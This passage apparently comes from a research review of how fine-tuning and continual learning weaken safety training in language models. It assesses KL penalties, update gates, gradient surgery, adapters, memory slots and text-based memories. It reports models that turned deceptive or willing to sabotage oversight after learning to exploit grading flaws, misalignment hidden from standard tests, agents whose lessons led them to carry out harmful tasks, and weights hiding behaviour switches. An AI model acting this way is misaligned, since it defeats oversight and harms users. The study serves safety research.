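| LLaMA-3.1-8B, before training | 100% | 3.2% |
| Strongest pull | 72% | 15.1% |
| Random | 78% | 9.8% |
| Middling pull | 88% | 4.9% |

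Bach and colleagues explain this by elasticity, an idea from earlier work by Ji and colleagues. A model learns from far more data in pretraining than in safety training, so further training tends to move it back towards its pretrained behaviour. On this account, the examples with the strongest effect are those where safety training had changed the model most, and training on them reverses the change. The KL measurements are consistent with this explanation. After training on the strongest examples, Qwen was 0.14 nats from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its safety-trained one, while after training on the middling examples the figures were 0.18 and 0.17.

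The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. When Bach's group checked whether the strong pulls pointed back towards the pretrained weights, they found modest correlations, only in the last layer, and in different parts of it for the two models. They also report that the strongest examples were mainly short-answer tasks such as classification, where a model that tends to give long answers has to learn to give short ones. A model trained to answer in two words may lose the habit of opening with a refusal, which would explain the pattern without any pull towards the pretrained weights.

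This finding only partly supports caps on weight updates. Examples with larger gradients do more harm, so size carries some information. But gradient clipping, the standard way to cap the size of a training step, was not enough to protect safety in these tests, which suggests that the problem is the kind of change these examples cause. Leaving out the high-gradient examples worked better. In a sequence of four tasks on Qwen3-4B, 16.6% of harmful requests succeeded after ordinary training and 6.0% after training on examples with mid-sized gradients. Training only on the examples with the smallest gradients lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points across three models.

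The training method also affects how much a model's values shift. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on maths and programming, either by having them imitate worked solutions or by reinforcement learning with rewards for verified answers. They tracked 15 traits, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Imitation moved the measures by 5 percentage points on average, with individual shifts from −26 to +18, and about half the shifts were improvements. Reinforcement learning moved them by 1.5 points. Drift under imitation built up during training, and even when some traits seemed to recover, the models' internal representations kept moving away from where they started.

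This is mildly reassuring for services that learn from rewards, like the imaginary CodeBot, but only if the rewards are correct. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned too, even though the only feedback on each reply was a single number.

### Models and data that resist

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and counted the effect only where a model did significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two open models affected with both seeds each have more than 200 billion weights.

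That seems hard to reconcile with Turner's result in a model of half a billion weights. Differences in training data probably explain most of the gap. Insecure code is a weak trigger of misalignment, and when Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on their tests. The test questions are about safety and harm, so part of the result is the models doing what they had just learned to do.

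They also argue that the effect comes from training for too long. In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, stopping early kept an average of 93% of the task learning with no significant misalignment. In GPT-4o, a learning rate 0.03 times the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that gentler updates help. The benefit didn't carry over to medical advice, where misalignment came early and they never avoided it while keeping 90% of the task learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also varied the learning schedule and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar training loss.

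The newest open models give the most encouraging results. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 flawed datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, expressing each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become. They excluded questions from the training domain. Matching control models trained on good answers barely changed. Ministral-3-14B changed most, by 0.57, and Llama-3.3-70B changed by 0.31. The two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed by 0.08 and 0.001.

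Neither result settles whether newer models are safer. Adapters reach the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, because the rest use a different design, so the training may have had limited room to change the model. Gemma-4-31B has a low average, but its deception rate rose by 0.43, though from an already high level. Ministral lost nearly seven points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

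Better pretraining doesn't seem to make models resistant to misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining text showed AI systems behaving well. All four of its models, including those that had behaved best beforehand, became misaligned after training on each of the three flawed datasets. None of these experiments used a commercial flagship model from 2026.

### Undoing the damage

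A small update can apparently also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o copy trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps, which they count as about 120 examples, the only remaining sign of misalignment was one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad training also weakens some features of the normal assistant, and that strengthening them again re-aligns the model.

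This supports the view that emergent misalignment is shallow, and that a company that notices it can fix it with little further training. However, the model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one corrected with secure code, so the training had hidden the general misalignment better than it had removed its cause. Some behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 training steps.

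In Rao and colleagues' first runs, 40 good examples were enough to realign Qwen2.5-14B, and a further round of bad advice barely affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. The effect of a superficial difference between datasets can thus easily be mistaken for a repair, though this doesn't show that Wang's group made the same mistake.

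Repairs can also hide a problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three mitigations used in production. All three reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only in particular contexts, some of them harmless, and ordinary tests didn't trigger it. In a service that updates every few hours, such a fix could pass the release tests.

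### From one bad dataset to a live service

Most of these experiments use data in which every example is flawed. Real feedback is mixed, so Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona feature was already more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero, so a service whose rewards are mostly sound may still be at risk. Nobody has run such a mixture through hundreds of updates to see whether the feature keeps becoming more active.

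Cheating is the more realistic worry for a coding assistant. When Wang's group trained models to exploit flaws in the grading of real programming problems, the models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions, but they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Those traits would matter most in CodeBot, and the standard questions would not have revealed them.

The tests are also limited because they score only a model's answers. A model that has picked up a villain's voice will use it to answer a question such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?", but this doesn't show whether the model would pursue any goal across a long task with tools when nobody has asked it about world domination. Some evidence does suggest a change in more than how the model talks, since the retrained o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in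 its private reasoning before it answered. Yet 120 examples of secure code would hardly be expected to dislodge a settled goal, so the effect in these studies may be better described as a change of character that could become a change of goal if the training continued.

The runs are also too short to tell. Schreiber and Goldstein's took about 43 steps. The longest sequences, from Rao's and Bach's groups, had three and four stages, while a service that updates every five hours makes about 1,750 updates a year. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained theirs twice, three models became misaligned with one random seed but not the other. A company that updates a live model gets one run and can't know in advance whether the model will become misaligned.

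## Experiments on anchoring and gating updates during fine-tuning

The models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training had no constraint keeping them near their starting points. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) repeated that kind of training with five defences, including a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

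The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on four flawed datasets: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They added a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training examples. They then measured each model's broad misalignment with 24 open-ended questions unrelated to its training, and its narrow misalignment with 30 unseen questions from the field it was trained on. Narrow misalignment indicates how much the model has learned from the flawed data, so a defence that lowers both kinds equally may only be stopping the model from learning.

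Averaged over the four datasets, the shares of misaligned answers were:

| Penalty strength λ | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

At a penalty strength of 0.03, the model learned almost all of the narrow behavior it was trained on, yet broad misalignment fell by 43%, so the penalty wasn't merely slowing training. But no strength removed the broad misalignment and left the narrow behavior intact. At 0.1, which Kaczér's group chose for its main comparison, broad misalignment fell by 91% and narrow misalignment by 46%.

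Even after the 91% reduction, the penalised model gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions about twenty times as often as the vetted checkpoint, which gave them 0.08% of the time. Each figure comes from a single run. A model with 32 billion weights showed the same pattern at 0.1, and its broad misalignment fell from 30% to 2.8% and its narrow misalignment from 44% to 19%.

The penalty hindered learning on some harmless tasks more than others. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic test in which the symbols change meaning, so that a plus sign means "multiply", for example. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the model to between 30% and 38% correct on the three altered versions. With a penalty of 0.1, it stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before fine-tuning. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty (45%) than without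 it (42%). They also trained a smaller Qwen model on school maths by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with a penalty of 0.1 and to 78% with 0.3, but fell to 61% with 1.0.

The researchers recommended a different defence, which mixes a small amount of good data into the training set. They chose ordinary questions and answers that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. Adding 5% of this data cut broad misalignment in the 7-billion-weight model by 94%, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour it was trained on and the altered arithmetic. But in the larger model, the KL penalty did better on three of the four datasets. After training on bad medical advice, for example, it left 2.5% broad misalignment, compared with 7.9% for the mixture.

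Another defence, steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training to reduce the pressure on the weights to shift that way. It removed 97% of the broad misalignment in the smaller model but ruined reinforcement learning on maths, where accuracy ended at 38%. A penalty on changes in the activations had almost no effect.

Kaczér's group also cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment suppressed with a KL penalty returns after a little further training without the penalty. If so, the penalty keeps the model out of a misaligned state without making that state harder to reach. A service that dropped the penalty for a few updates, perhaps so its model could learn a new task faster, could lose most of the protection.

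### The penalty on ordinary data

Elcock and colleagues tested a KL penalty on worked solutions to maths and programming problems, using two models with about 3 billion weights each. They made 112 comparisons between the trained models and their originals on a range of alignment measures.

Ordinary fine-tuning moved the measures by 4.68 percentage points on average. A penalty of 0.05 reduced that to 4.26 points, 0.1 to 3.80 and 0.5 to 2.29. With the strongest penalty, the number of measures that had clearly shifted fell from 32 to 13, and the number that had clearly stayed within 5 points of the original rose from 33 to 46. The rest, close to half, were too uncertain to classify. The penalty also partly restored the internal difference between the requests a model refuses and those it answers. In one Qwen model, that difference was 87% of its original size under the weakest penalty and 92%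 under stronger ones.

A fairly strong penalty roughly halved the drift, but it also reduced changes for the better, because it depends only on distance from the original. Elcock's group describes the penalty as a way to trade off free change against preserved alignment. They report the drift of the penalised models but not how much the penalty reduced maths or programming skill, so a company couldn't use these results to choose a penalty strength. They also doubt that stopping training early could replace the penalty, since much of the drift had already appeared by the time the models had learned the task.

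### An anchored product with no unanchored comparison

*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes a KL anchor in a model from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Writer fine-tuned GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, on a small set of machine-written examples of an agent using tools. The loss included a penalty of strength 0.1 for diverging from a frozen copy of GLM-5.2. Writer computed this penalty only on the tokens of the training examples, not on text the model had generated itself, so it only roughly approximates the full divergence.

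The researchers write that the anchor preserves the base model's general capabilities. They say it can reasonably be expected to limit drift in refusals too, but they have not verified this "with rigorous experimentation".

Du and colleagues did run a partial test on 500 expert-written harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless twin. On the harmful prompts, the base model scored 58.4 for safety, and Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 without its system message (the instructions a company adds to every conversation). The two scored almost the same on the harmless prompts. Du and colleagues call the results nearly identical, and a three-point gap on 500 prompts may be due to chance. With the system message, Palmyra x6 scored 67.0, which is useful for judging the whole product but doesn't show how training changed the underlying model.

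The test can't show whether the anchor helped, because Writer didn't publish safety scores for a model trained on the same data without the anchor. The company also trained for a single pass over a small dataset at a very low learning rate, which alone might have kept the refusals intact.

The same doubt arose in 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller models to copy it, and then trained policies against the copies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell, and a KL penalty helped about as much as stopping early. They warned that the result might depend on their settings.

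Later work has looked for the conditions under which a penalty fails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* traced one kind of failure to rare, enormous reward errors, and Laidlaw and colleagues traced another to limits on actions that ignore the states an agent reaches. For safety, early stopping is still the right comparison, as in Gao's work, but Kaczér's results suggest that a penalty may sometimes do better. On bad medical advice, where early stopping didn't work for Schreiber and Goldstein, a penalty of 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 19.8% to 10.3% without weakening the narrow lesson. The models and measures differ, so this is only a hint.

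### Gates that merge, shrink or reject an update

A penalty acts during training, whereas a gate tests an update after training has finished. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built a gate for SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own study material about a new text and trains on it. Each round of SEAL produces an adapter, and the system merges one adapter after another into the model. STABLE adds a test before each merge:

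1. The system trains an adapter on the new text.
2. A program puts anchor questions, about texts from earlier rounds, to the model with and without the adapter.
3. The program computes a forgetting score, using whichever of three measures the operator has chosen. The exact-match measure is the drop in the share of anchor questions the model answers correctly. The bits measure is the model's loss of confidence in its own answers, in bits per token. The KL measure is the divergence of the adapted model from the unadapted one, also in bits per token.
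4. If the score is within the budget, the system merges the whole adapter.
5. If the score is over the budget, the program multiplies the adapter by a factor between 0.1 and 1 and searches for the largest factor that fits.
6. If even a tenth of the adapter is too much, the system rejects the update.

Hoy and Celik ran each version of the gate on Qwen2.5-7B through 12 sequences of eight edits. The gate accepts the first edit in each sequence without testing it because there is nothing yet to forget, leaving 84 gated edits per version. The accuracy figures in the table are average changes from the original model over the eight steps.

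| Gate and budget | Merged whole | Shrunk | Rejected | Change in accuracy | Drift from the original (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 7 points | 43 | 41 | 0 | +5.0 points | 1.39 |
| Bits, 0.08 per token | 34 | 50 | 0 | +2.7 points | 1.35 |
| KL, 0.7 bits per token | 60 | 15 | 9 | +1.9 points | 1.56 |
| KL, 0.5 bits per token | 42 | 25 | 17 | −2.5 points | 1.46 |

The gate that measured accuracy directly gave the best accuracy, but the ranking is uncertain because the standard error at each step was around 7 points. Tightening the KL budget from 0.7 to 0.5 turned a small gain into a loss and hardly reduced the total drift. Hoy and Celik compared the gates with each other and with the original model, but not with ungated merging, so the results don't show how much forgetting the gates prevented.

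The drift column shows the effect of a moving anchor. Each edit had to stay within 0.7 bits of the model just before it, and after eight edits the model was 1.56 bits from the original. The individual steps add up to more than that, about 2.5 bits for the seven that Hoy and Celik measured. The edits evidently didn't all move the model in the same direction, which makes sense because each one taught an unrelated set of facts.

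The budget is also far too loose for safety. A limit of 0.7 bits is about 0.49 nats per token, so a 20-token answer may diverge by nearly 10 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million event about 75% likely. Hoy and Celik also removed extreme KL values before averaging the drift. They explain that these values came from single tokens to which the reference gave almost no probability and the adapted model gave much more. Removing them is reasonable in a study of forgotten facts, but a safety test would need to examine those tokens first. STABLE contains no safety test, and its questions check only factual recall.

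### Gradient surgery

A gate that shrinks an update shrinks its useful and harmful parts together. Gradient surgery tries to remove only the harmful part at each training step.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at each step. One, *g*, comes from the user's data. The other, *s*, comes from a trusted set of 100 safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. If the dot product *g*·*s* is negative, a step that improves the user's task will also make the model worse on the safety examples. In that case they replace *g* with

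$$g' = g-\frac{g\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with *g* = (3, −1) and *s* = (0, 2). The dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict, and the formula gives *g*′ = (3, 0). The user's data can still change the first weight but can no longer push the second one against the safety examples. The method then adds *s*, multiplied by a chosen strength, so that each step also pulls the model back towards safe behaviour. The safety gradient comes from the KL divergence between the original model and the updated one on the 100 examples. SafeGrad is therefore a KL penalty with a fixed anchor on safety prompts, combined with gradient surgery.

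The main test of SafeGrad fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, with harmful examples making up between 5% and 25% of the data. The model was then given 1,000 harmful instructions. It gave unsafe replies to an average of 49% of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 4% after fine-tuning with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% without. Mixing safety examples into the data instead led to 3.1% unsafe replies when 5% of the data was harmful, but 37.5% when 25% was harmful.

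Researchers disagree about whether harmless data create any conflict for gradient surgery to remove. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the safety and task gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. It was 0.02 for clean data, meaning no conflict on average, and fell to −0.16 when all the data were harmful. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that the two gradients often conflict even for ordinary maths and code. They looked at the few directions that hold most of the safety gradient, where a conflict can be strong even if it disappears in an average over all the weights. The two studies also used different tasks, so both findings may be right.

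Zhang and colleagues also found that existing defences weaken as fine-tuning gets longer. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a harmless dataset of database queries, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after five passes over the data and to 45% after twenty. They tried four defences that use some safety data during training. The best held the share to 10.8% after five passes but only to 25% after twenty. On maths data, the corresponding figures for the same defence were 2.9% and 7.3%. The other defences also got worse with every longer run, on all three models tested. The researchers think the task keeps pushing the model towards unsafe behaviour, and the defences weaken this push without removing it. Their own method, SPF, removes the parts of each gradient that conflict with the main safety directions, which they say can be found from a single example.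 They report that it recovers nearly all of the original safety, even after long training.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a version of gradient surgery that randomly chooses which gradient to trim when the two conflict, to avoid always sacrificing the user's task. On about half of the conflicting steps, the user's gradient goes through whole, including the part that weakens safety. A company that cares more about its vetted safety behaviour would have reason to prefer the one-sided rule, which always trims the user's gradient.

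Even one-sided surgery does not guarantee that the safety loss won't rise. The corrected gradient is at right angles to the safety gradient, so a very small step leaves the safety loss unchanged, but a larger step can still raise it because the loss surface curves. Yi's group also used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the update it applies is not exactly at right angles to the safety gradient. These errors are small at each step but can add up over the many steps taken by a service that keeps updating.

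### Which prompts the penalty sees

Kaczér's, Elcock's and Du's groups all computed their KL penalties on the training examples. This takes little extra compute, because the engineers only have to run the reference model on text they are already using. But it restrains the model on the same prompts where the company wants it to change. This probably explains much of the arithmetic failure, since the original model strongly predicted answers that treat a plus sign as "add". On all other prompts, the penalty protects the model's behavior only indirectly, through the weights those prompts share with the training prompts.

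This indirect protection works, but only partly. In Kaczér's tests, the penalty reduced misaligned answers to 24 open-ended questions that were not used to compute it. In Elcock's, 13 of the 112 measures clearly shifted even under the strongest penalty, after training on only maths and code.

Protected prompts avoid part of this problem. SafeGrad's penalty applies only to the safety examples, and accuracy on the user's task fell by less than a point. The groups used different models and data, so we can't tell from their results how much of that advantage comes from the choice of prompts. Protected prompts also leave new gaps, because a hundred harmful requests with refusals protect refusal but do little to prevent flattery, deception or sabotage of oversight. A penalty computed on requests for malware would probably have missed the deceptiveness that Wang and colleagues found in models trained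 to exploit flaws in grading.

A protected set made up mostly of refusals can also do damage. Kaczér and colleagues ranked good examples by how hard they were for misaligned models to predict. Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers had to filter the refusals out. A protected set would be better if it mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, ordinary conversations, and situations in which a model might deceive its user, with a separate budget for each group.

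Engineers also need held-out prompts that they never use in a penalty, a gate or a round of surgery. Once training pulls a model towards its reference on a set of prompts, low divergence on that set shows only that the training worked there. Held-out prompts of the same kinds can show whether the protection carries over.

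## Experiments that confine learning to a removable part of the model

Engineers can freeze the vetted checkpoint and put everything the model learns later into a separate part, such as an adapter, a memory layer, the small range within which each weight can move and still round to the same value, or a store of text. If the learning goes wrong, they can discard that part and recover the vetted checkpoint exactly, without working out which weights hold the unwanted learning. Penalties and gates, by contrast, leave every weight free to move and try to limit the effects.

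Freezing the core also gives reviewers less to inspect, because every change since the safety evaluation is in the added part. But the evaluators tested only the core, and customers use it together with the added part.

Bach's group found that learning from harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and *SaLoRA* (2025) reports the same for ordinary adapters in every model tested. Realigning the models afterwards recovered only part of the loss, but a modified adapter kept the rate of harmful replies close to the original model's. The rank-one adapters that made models broadly misaligned were removable too. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small adapter can have broad effects because its output is added to the model's internal values at every token, whatever the topic. If CodeBot learns about database queries through an adapter,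 that adapter is also active when somebody asks for malware.

### Updates that fit inside the rounding

The in-cell method of Liu and colleagues keeps each weight's update within the weight's cell, the range of original values that compression rounds to the same code. A 4-bit model stores every weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of 64 weights shares a scale that turns the codes into numbers.

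Suppose one code stands for 0.20 and its neighbours stand for 0.10 and 0.30. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 then rounds to 0.20. The method leaves a margin of 1% of this range at each end, so an update can move the weight anywhere from 0.151 to 0.249. If training moves it to 0.23, the model computes with 0.23, but rounding still gives 0.20. Discarding the update file removes the extra 0.03.

The served weights are

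$$W=\hat W+M\odot\tanh(s\,BA^{\top}),$$

where Ŵ holds the released weights, *M* holds the distance from each weight to the nearer edge of its cell, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, *s* is a fixed number, and *A* and *B* are two small matrices that training adjusts. Since tanh always lies strictly between −1 and 1, no data or learning rate can push a weight over the edge. For a model with 27 billion weights, *A* and *B* take up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes beside a released file of about 12.

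On published Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method taught 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. The largest test covered 24 billion weights, and every one rounded back to its stored code. In two long runs on a smaller model, one weight in 1.4 billion ended up outside its cell at the sixth update, so engineers still need to run the check each time. They also have to round with the released scales, because standard compression software computes its own. When Liu's group made random changes inside the cells and passed the weights to that software, 42% of the codes changed.

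Only the stored file is preserved exactly, and the model's behaviour can still change. In a model with 8 billion weights, the first of six updates lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, by 8.2 points while every stored code stayed the same. Attackers have also used the rounding range to build models that behave one way at full precision and another way after compression, so the range can hold a deliberate change of behaviour as well as facts. Liu and colleagues argue that an audit would catch a hidden update, because absorbing a set of facts moved the HellaSwag score by seven points. This argument is weaker for a switch that changes the model's behaviour only on rare prompts, which might not affect the score at all.

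The researchers acknowledge several limitations. All their updates taught facts, and they say the largest open question is whether skills can also be written into the cells. Of their 206 families of experiments, 190 used a single random seed, and no sequence was longer than six updates. They also expanded the weights to 16 or 32 bits to run the updated models, which gives up the memory savings that are the usual reason for compressing a model to 4 bits.

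### Memory slots in place of shared weights

In an ordinary network, nearly every weight helps to process every token, so learning one thing can disturb everything else. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) use a model in which one layer is a table of a million slots. For each token, the layer does four lookups, picks the 32 slots whose keys best match the query in each, and combines the values stored there. Training changes only a few of these values and freezes the rest of the model.

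Changing all the slots that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of them do general work such as handling grammar. Lin's group therefore scores each slot by

$$\frac{\text{lookups of this slot in the batch}}{\text{all lookups in the batch}}\times\ln\frac{N+1}{n+1},$$

where *N* is the number of background batches (1,000 batches of ordinary web text in the main tests) and *n* is the number of those that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 1% of the batch's lookups and appears in 9 background batches scores 0.046. A slot that accounts for 5% but appears in all 1,000 scores zero, so training leaves it alone unless there are too few better candidates. For short facts, training updates the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

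In the main experiment, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and was then tested on a different set of questions, NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with an adapter and 11% with sparse memory updates, when each method had taught it the same amount of new knowledge. The facts seem to be stored compactly. In one example, updating 25 slots was enough for the model to recall the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*.

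The choice of background text matters for safety because it determines which slots count as general. When Lin's group used the trivia questions as the background, the model forgot more of its other knowledge. Refusals are probably rare in ordinary web text, so slots used mainly for refusing could be classed as specialised and overwritten. Engineers could add harmful requests and refusals to the background, much as they choose protected prompts for a KL penalty, but the experiments measured only knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

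Engineers can restore the vetted model if they keep a copy of the original table. Removing one fact is harder if later facts have changed the same slots, because restoring the old values would also damage the later facts. A thousand steps of 500 slots each could in principle change half the table.

Most existing models don't have such a layer. Goyal and colleagues added memory layers to a Qwen model with half a billion weights by replacing three of its ordinary layers with memory tables and training the tables until the model worked again. A company that did this to a vetted model would have to evaluate it again before any continual learning began. In Goyal's experiments, the model learned new facts quickly and forgot little with sparse updates, while with full fine-tuning it learned less and got worse at arithmetic. The group also tried scoring slots by the KL divergence between their use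 and background use. This score compares how often the model uses each slot, so it doesn't limit how far the model's outputs can move. With this rule, the model forgot less than with Lin's on one set of facts and slightly more on another.

### Lessons kept as text

The simplest removable part is a store of notes that the model consults. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes building agents from three parts: a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory for facts and experiences. The agent stores new lessons in long-term memory first, so it can use them immediately without changing its weights.

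They compare several ways of storing those lessons. When each lesson has its own slot, whether as text or as a list of numbers, deleting one leaves the others intact. When a neural network stores them all, the lessons share weights, so removing one risks harming the rest. Plain text can also be read by a person and used by a different model. If CodeBot wrote "users who push back on refusals are usually professionals" in its notes, a reviewer could see the problem and delete the sentence.

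Even if the notes are readable, reviewers can't follow the whole process unless the system records which notes it retrieved and why, and the model explains in its reasoning how it used them. Keeping that record is difficult if the system searches by numerical similarity. Prompt optimisation learns from rewards and stores the result as text. A second model reads a batch of replies with their scores and rewrites the first model's instructions, so reviewers can read the new strategy directly.

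### A frozen core that becomes less safe

The clearest test of containment is in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved short lessons from them as text. For each new task, the system added the three most relevant lessons to the prompt, and the weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how many they carried out.

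All seven models became less safe on all three tests. The figures below are for five of them on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser. The last column is a control in which the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount.

| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
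| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Some of the smaller rises could be chance, but chance does not easily explain a rise in every model, and the control rules out prompt length as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most involved lessons about how to carry out a procedure. Some described ordinary steps, such as opening something and placing an object inside. Others described steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Successful harmless tasks teach an agent how to finish a job but contain no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more lessons made the agents even less safe, and safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

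Deleting the notes would return these agents exactly to their original behaviour, but the design didn't prevent the change. Reading the notes might not have revealed it, because each one was harmless. Parameter anchoring would have shown no movement. To catch the problem, evaluators would have had to test the agents on harmful requests with their notes in place.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect. After a coding agent built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion weights had accumulated memories, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With a second memory system, which stored past successes and failures, models acted unsafely in situations where they never had without memory. The paper attributes some of this unsafe behavior to specific incidents in the agent's experience, and a cap on the number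 of updates would do little to prevent behavior that arises this way.

Zhao's group let agents learn from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, as a deployed agent would. Storing lessons from refused tasks in the agents' memory reduced unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests. A company could look for a better balance between these lessons and the others, though it would have to keep adjusting that balance as the memory grew.

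### Shared modules and private ones

Companies also have to decide who shares a module. If each CodeBot customer has a private one, a user who gradually weakens its refusals affects only their own copy. But a service with a million customers then has a million different models, and no evaluator can fully test each one. With one shared module, evaluators have a single model to test, but anything harmful it learns from one group of users affects everyone.

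*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations each train a module on their own data, alongside a frozen public model, without sharing the data. A router then chooses which modules process each token. Deleting a module and its router entry guarantees that its owner's data no longer affect the model, because no other part learned from them. An optional final step would weaken this guarantee. It retunes the whole router on public examples that resemble each owner's private data, so traces of one owner's data could remain in the other modules' router entries.

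The combined model scored 41% higher than the public model on average, in relative terms, across 31 tasks. On some tests, no single private dataset helped, but several modules together did. The same could happen with harmful abilities, so testing each module separately isn't enough. A company that lets customers choose any combination of seven optional modules would be offering 128 models.

Modules that work well alone can also break the model when added together. Liu and colleagues gave each of four writers a quarter of every weight's rounding range, so that the four updates would fit inside it together. With all four updates added, the model recalled none of the facts, although its file could still be restored exactly. When the writers also trained their updates to leave the model's answers on neutral text unchanged, the combined model kept 51% of the facts. With two such writers, one on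 medicine and one on everything else, it kept 87%.

### Merging a module into the core

Removable parts tend not to stay separate. Adapters accumulate, text stores become slow to search, and a module can run out of space. When Liu's group ran sequences of updates on a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update typically left about 80% of the remaining room, so roughly a quarter was left after six updates. From then on the model can hardly learn, although every check on the file still passes.

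Liu's group restores the room for updates by rounding the current weights into a new file. This changed between 1% and 35% of the stored codes and lowered scores on four tests of general ability by an average of 0.8 points. Discarding a later update then restores the new file instead of the vetted one. Liu's group treats the new file as a major version that a company should announce and measure, while the smaller updates between major versions remain removable. For safety purposes, creating the new file is a re-anchoring and needs a full evaluation for the same reasons.

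Even before a merge, if a second adapter learns on top of the first, removing only the first leaves a combination that nobody trained or tested. Engineers can therefore safely undo such updates only in reverse order, unless each adapter was trained on the frozen core alone.

Dorovatas and colleagues propose occasionally training the core on what the long-term memory has accumulated. They argue that a permanently frozen model can't adapt to large changes in its surroundings, and that a growing memory makes every request more expensive to process. They expect forgetting and instability to be smaller problems because the core is rarely trained. Infrequent updates would also give a company time to run its full safety evaluation on each one. They acknowledge that merging adapters remains difficult and that low-rank updates can make forgetting worse.

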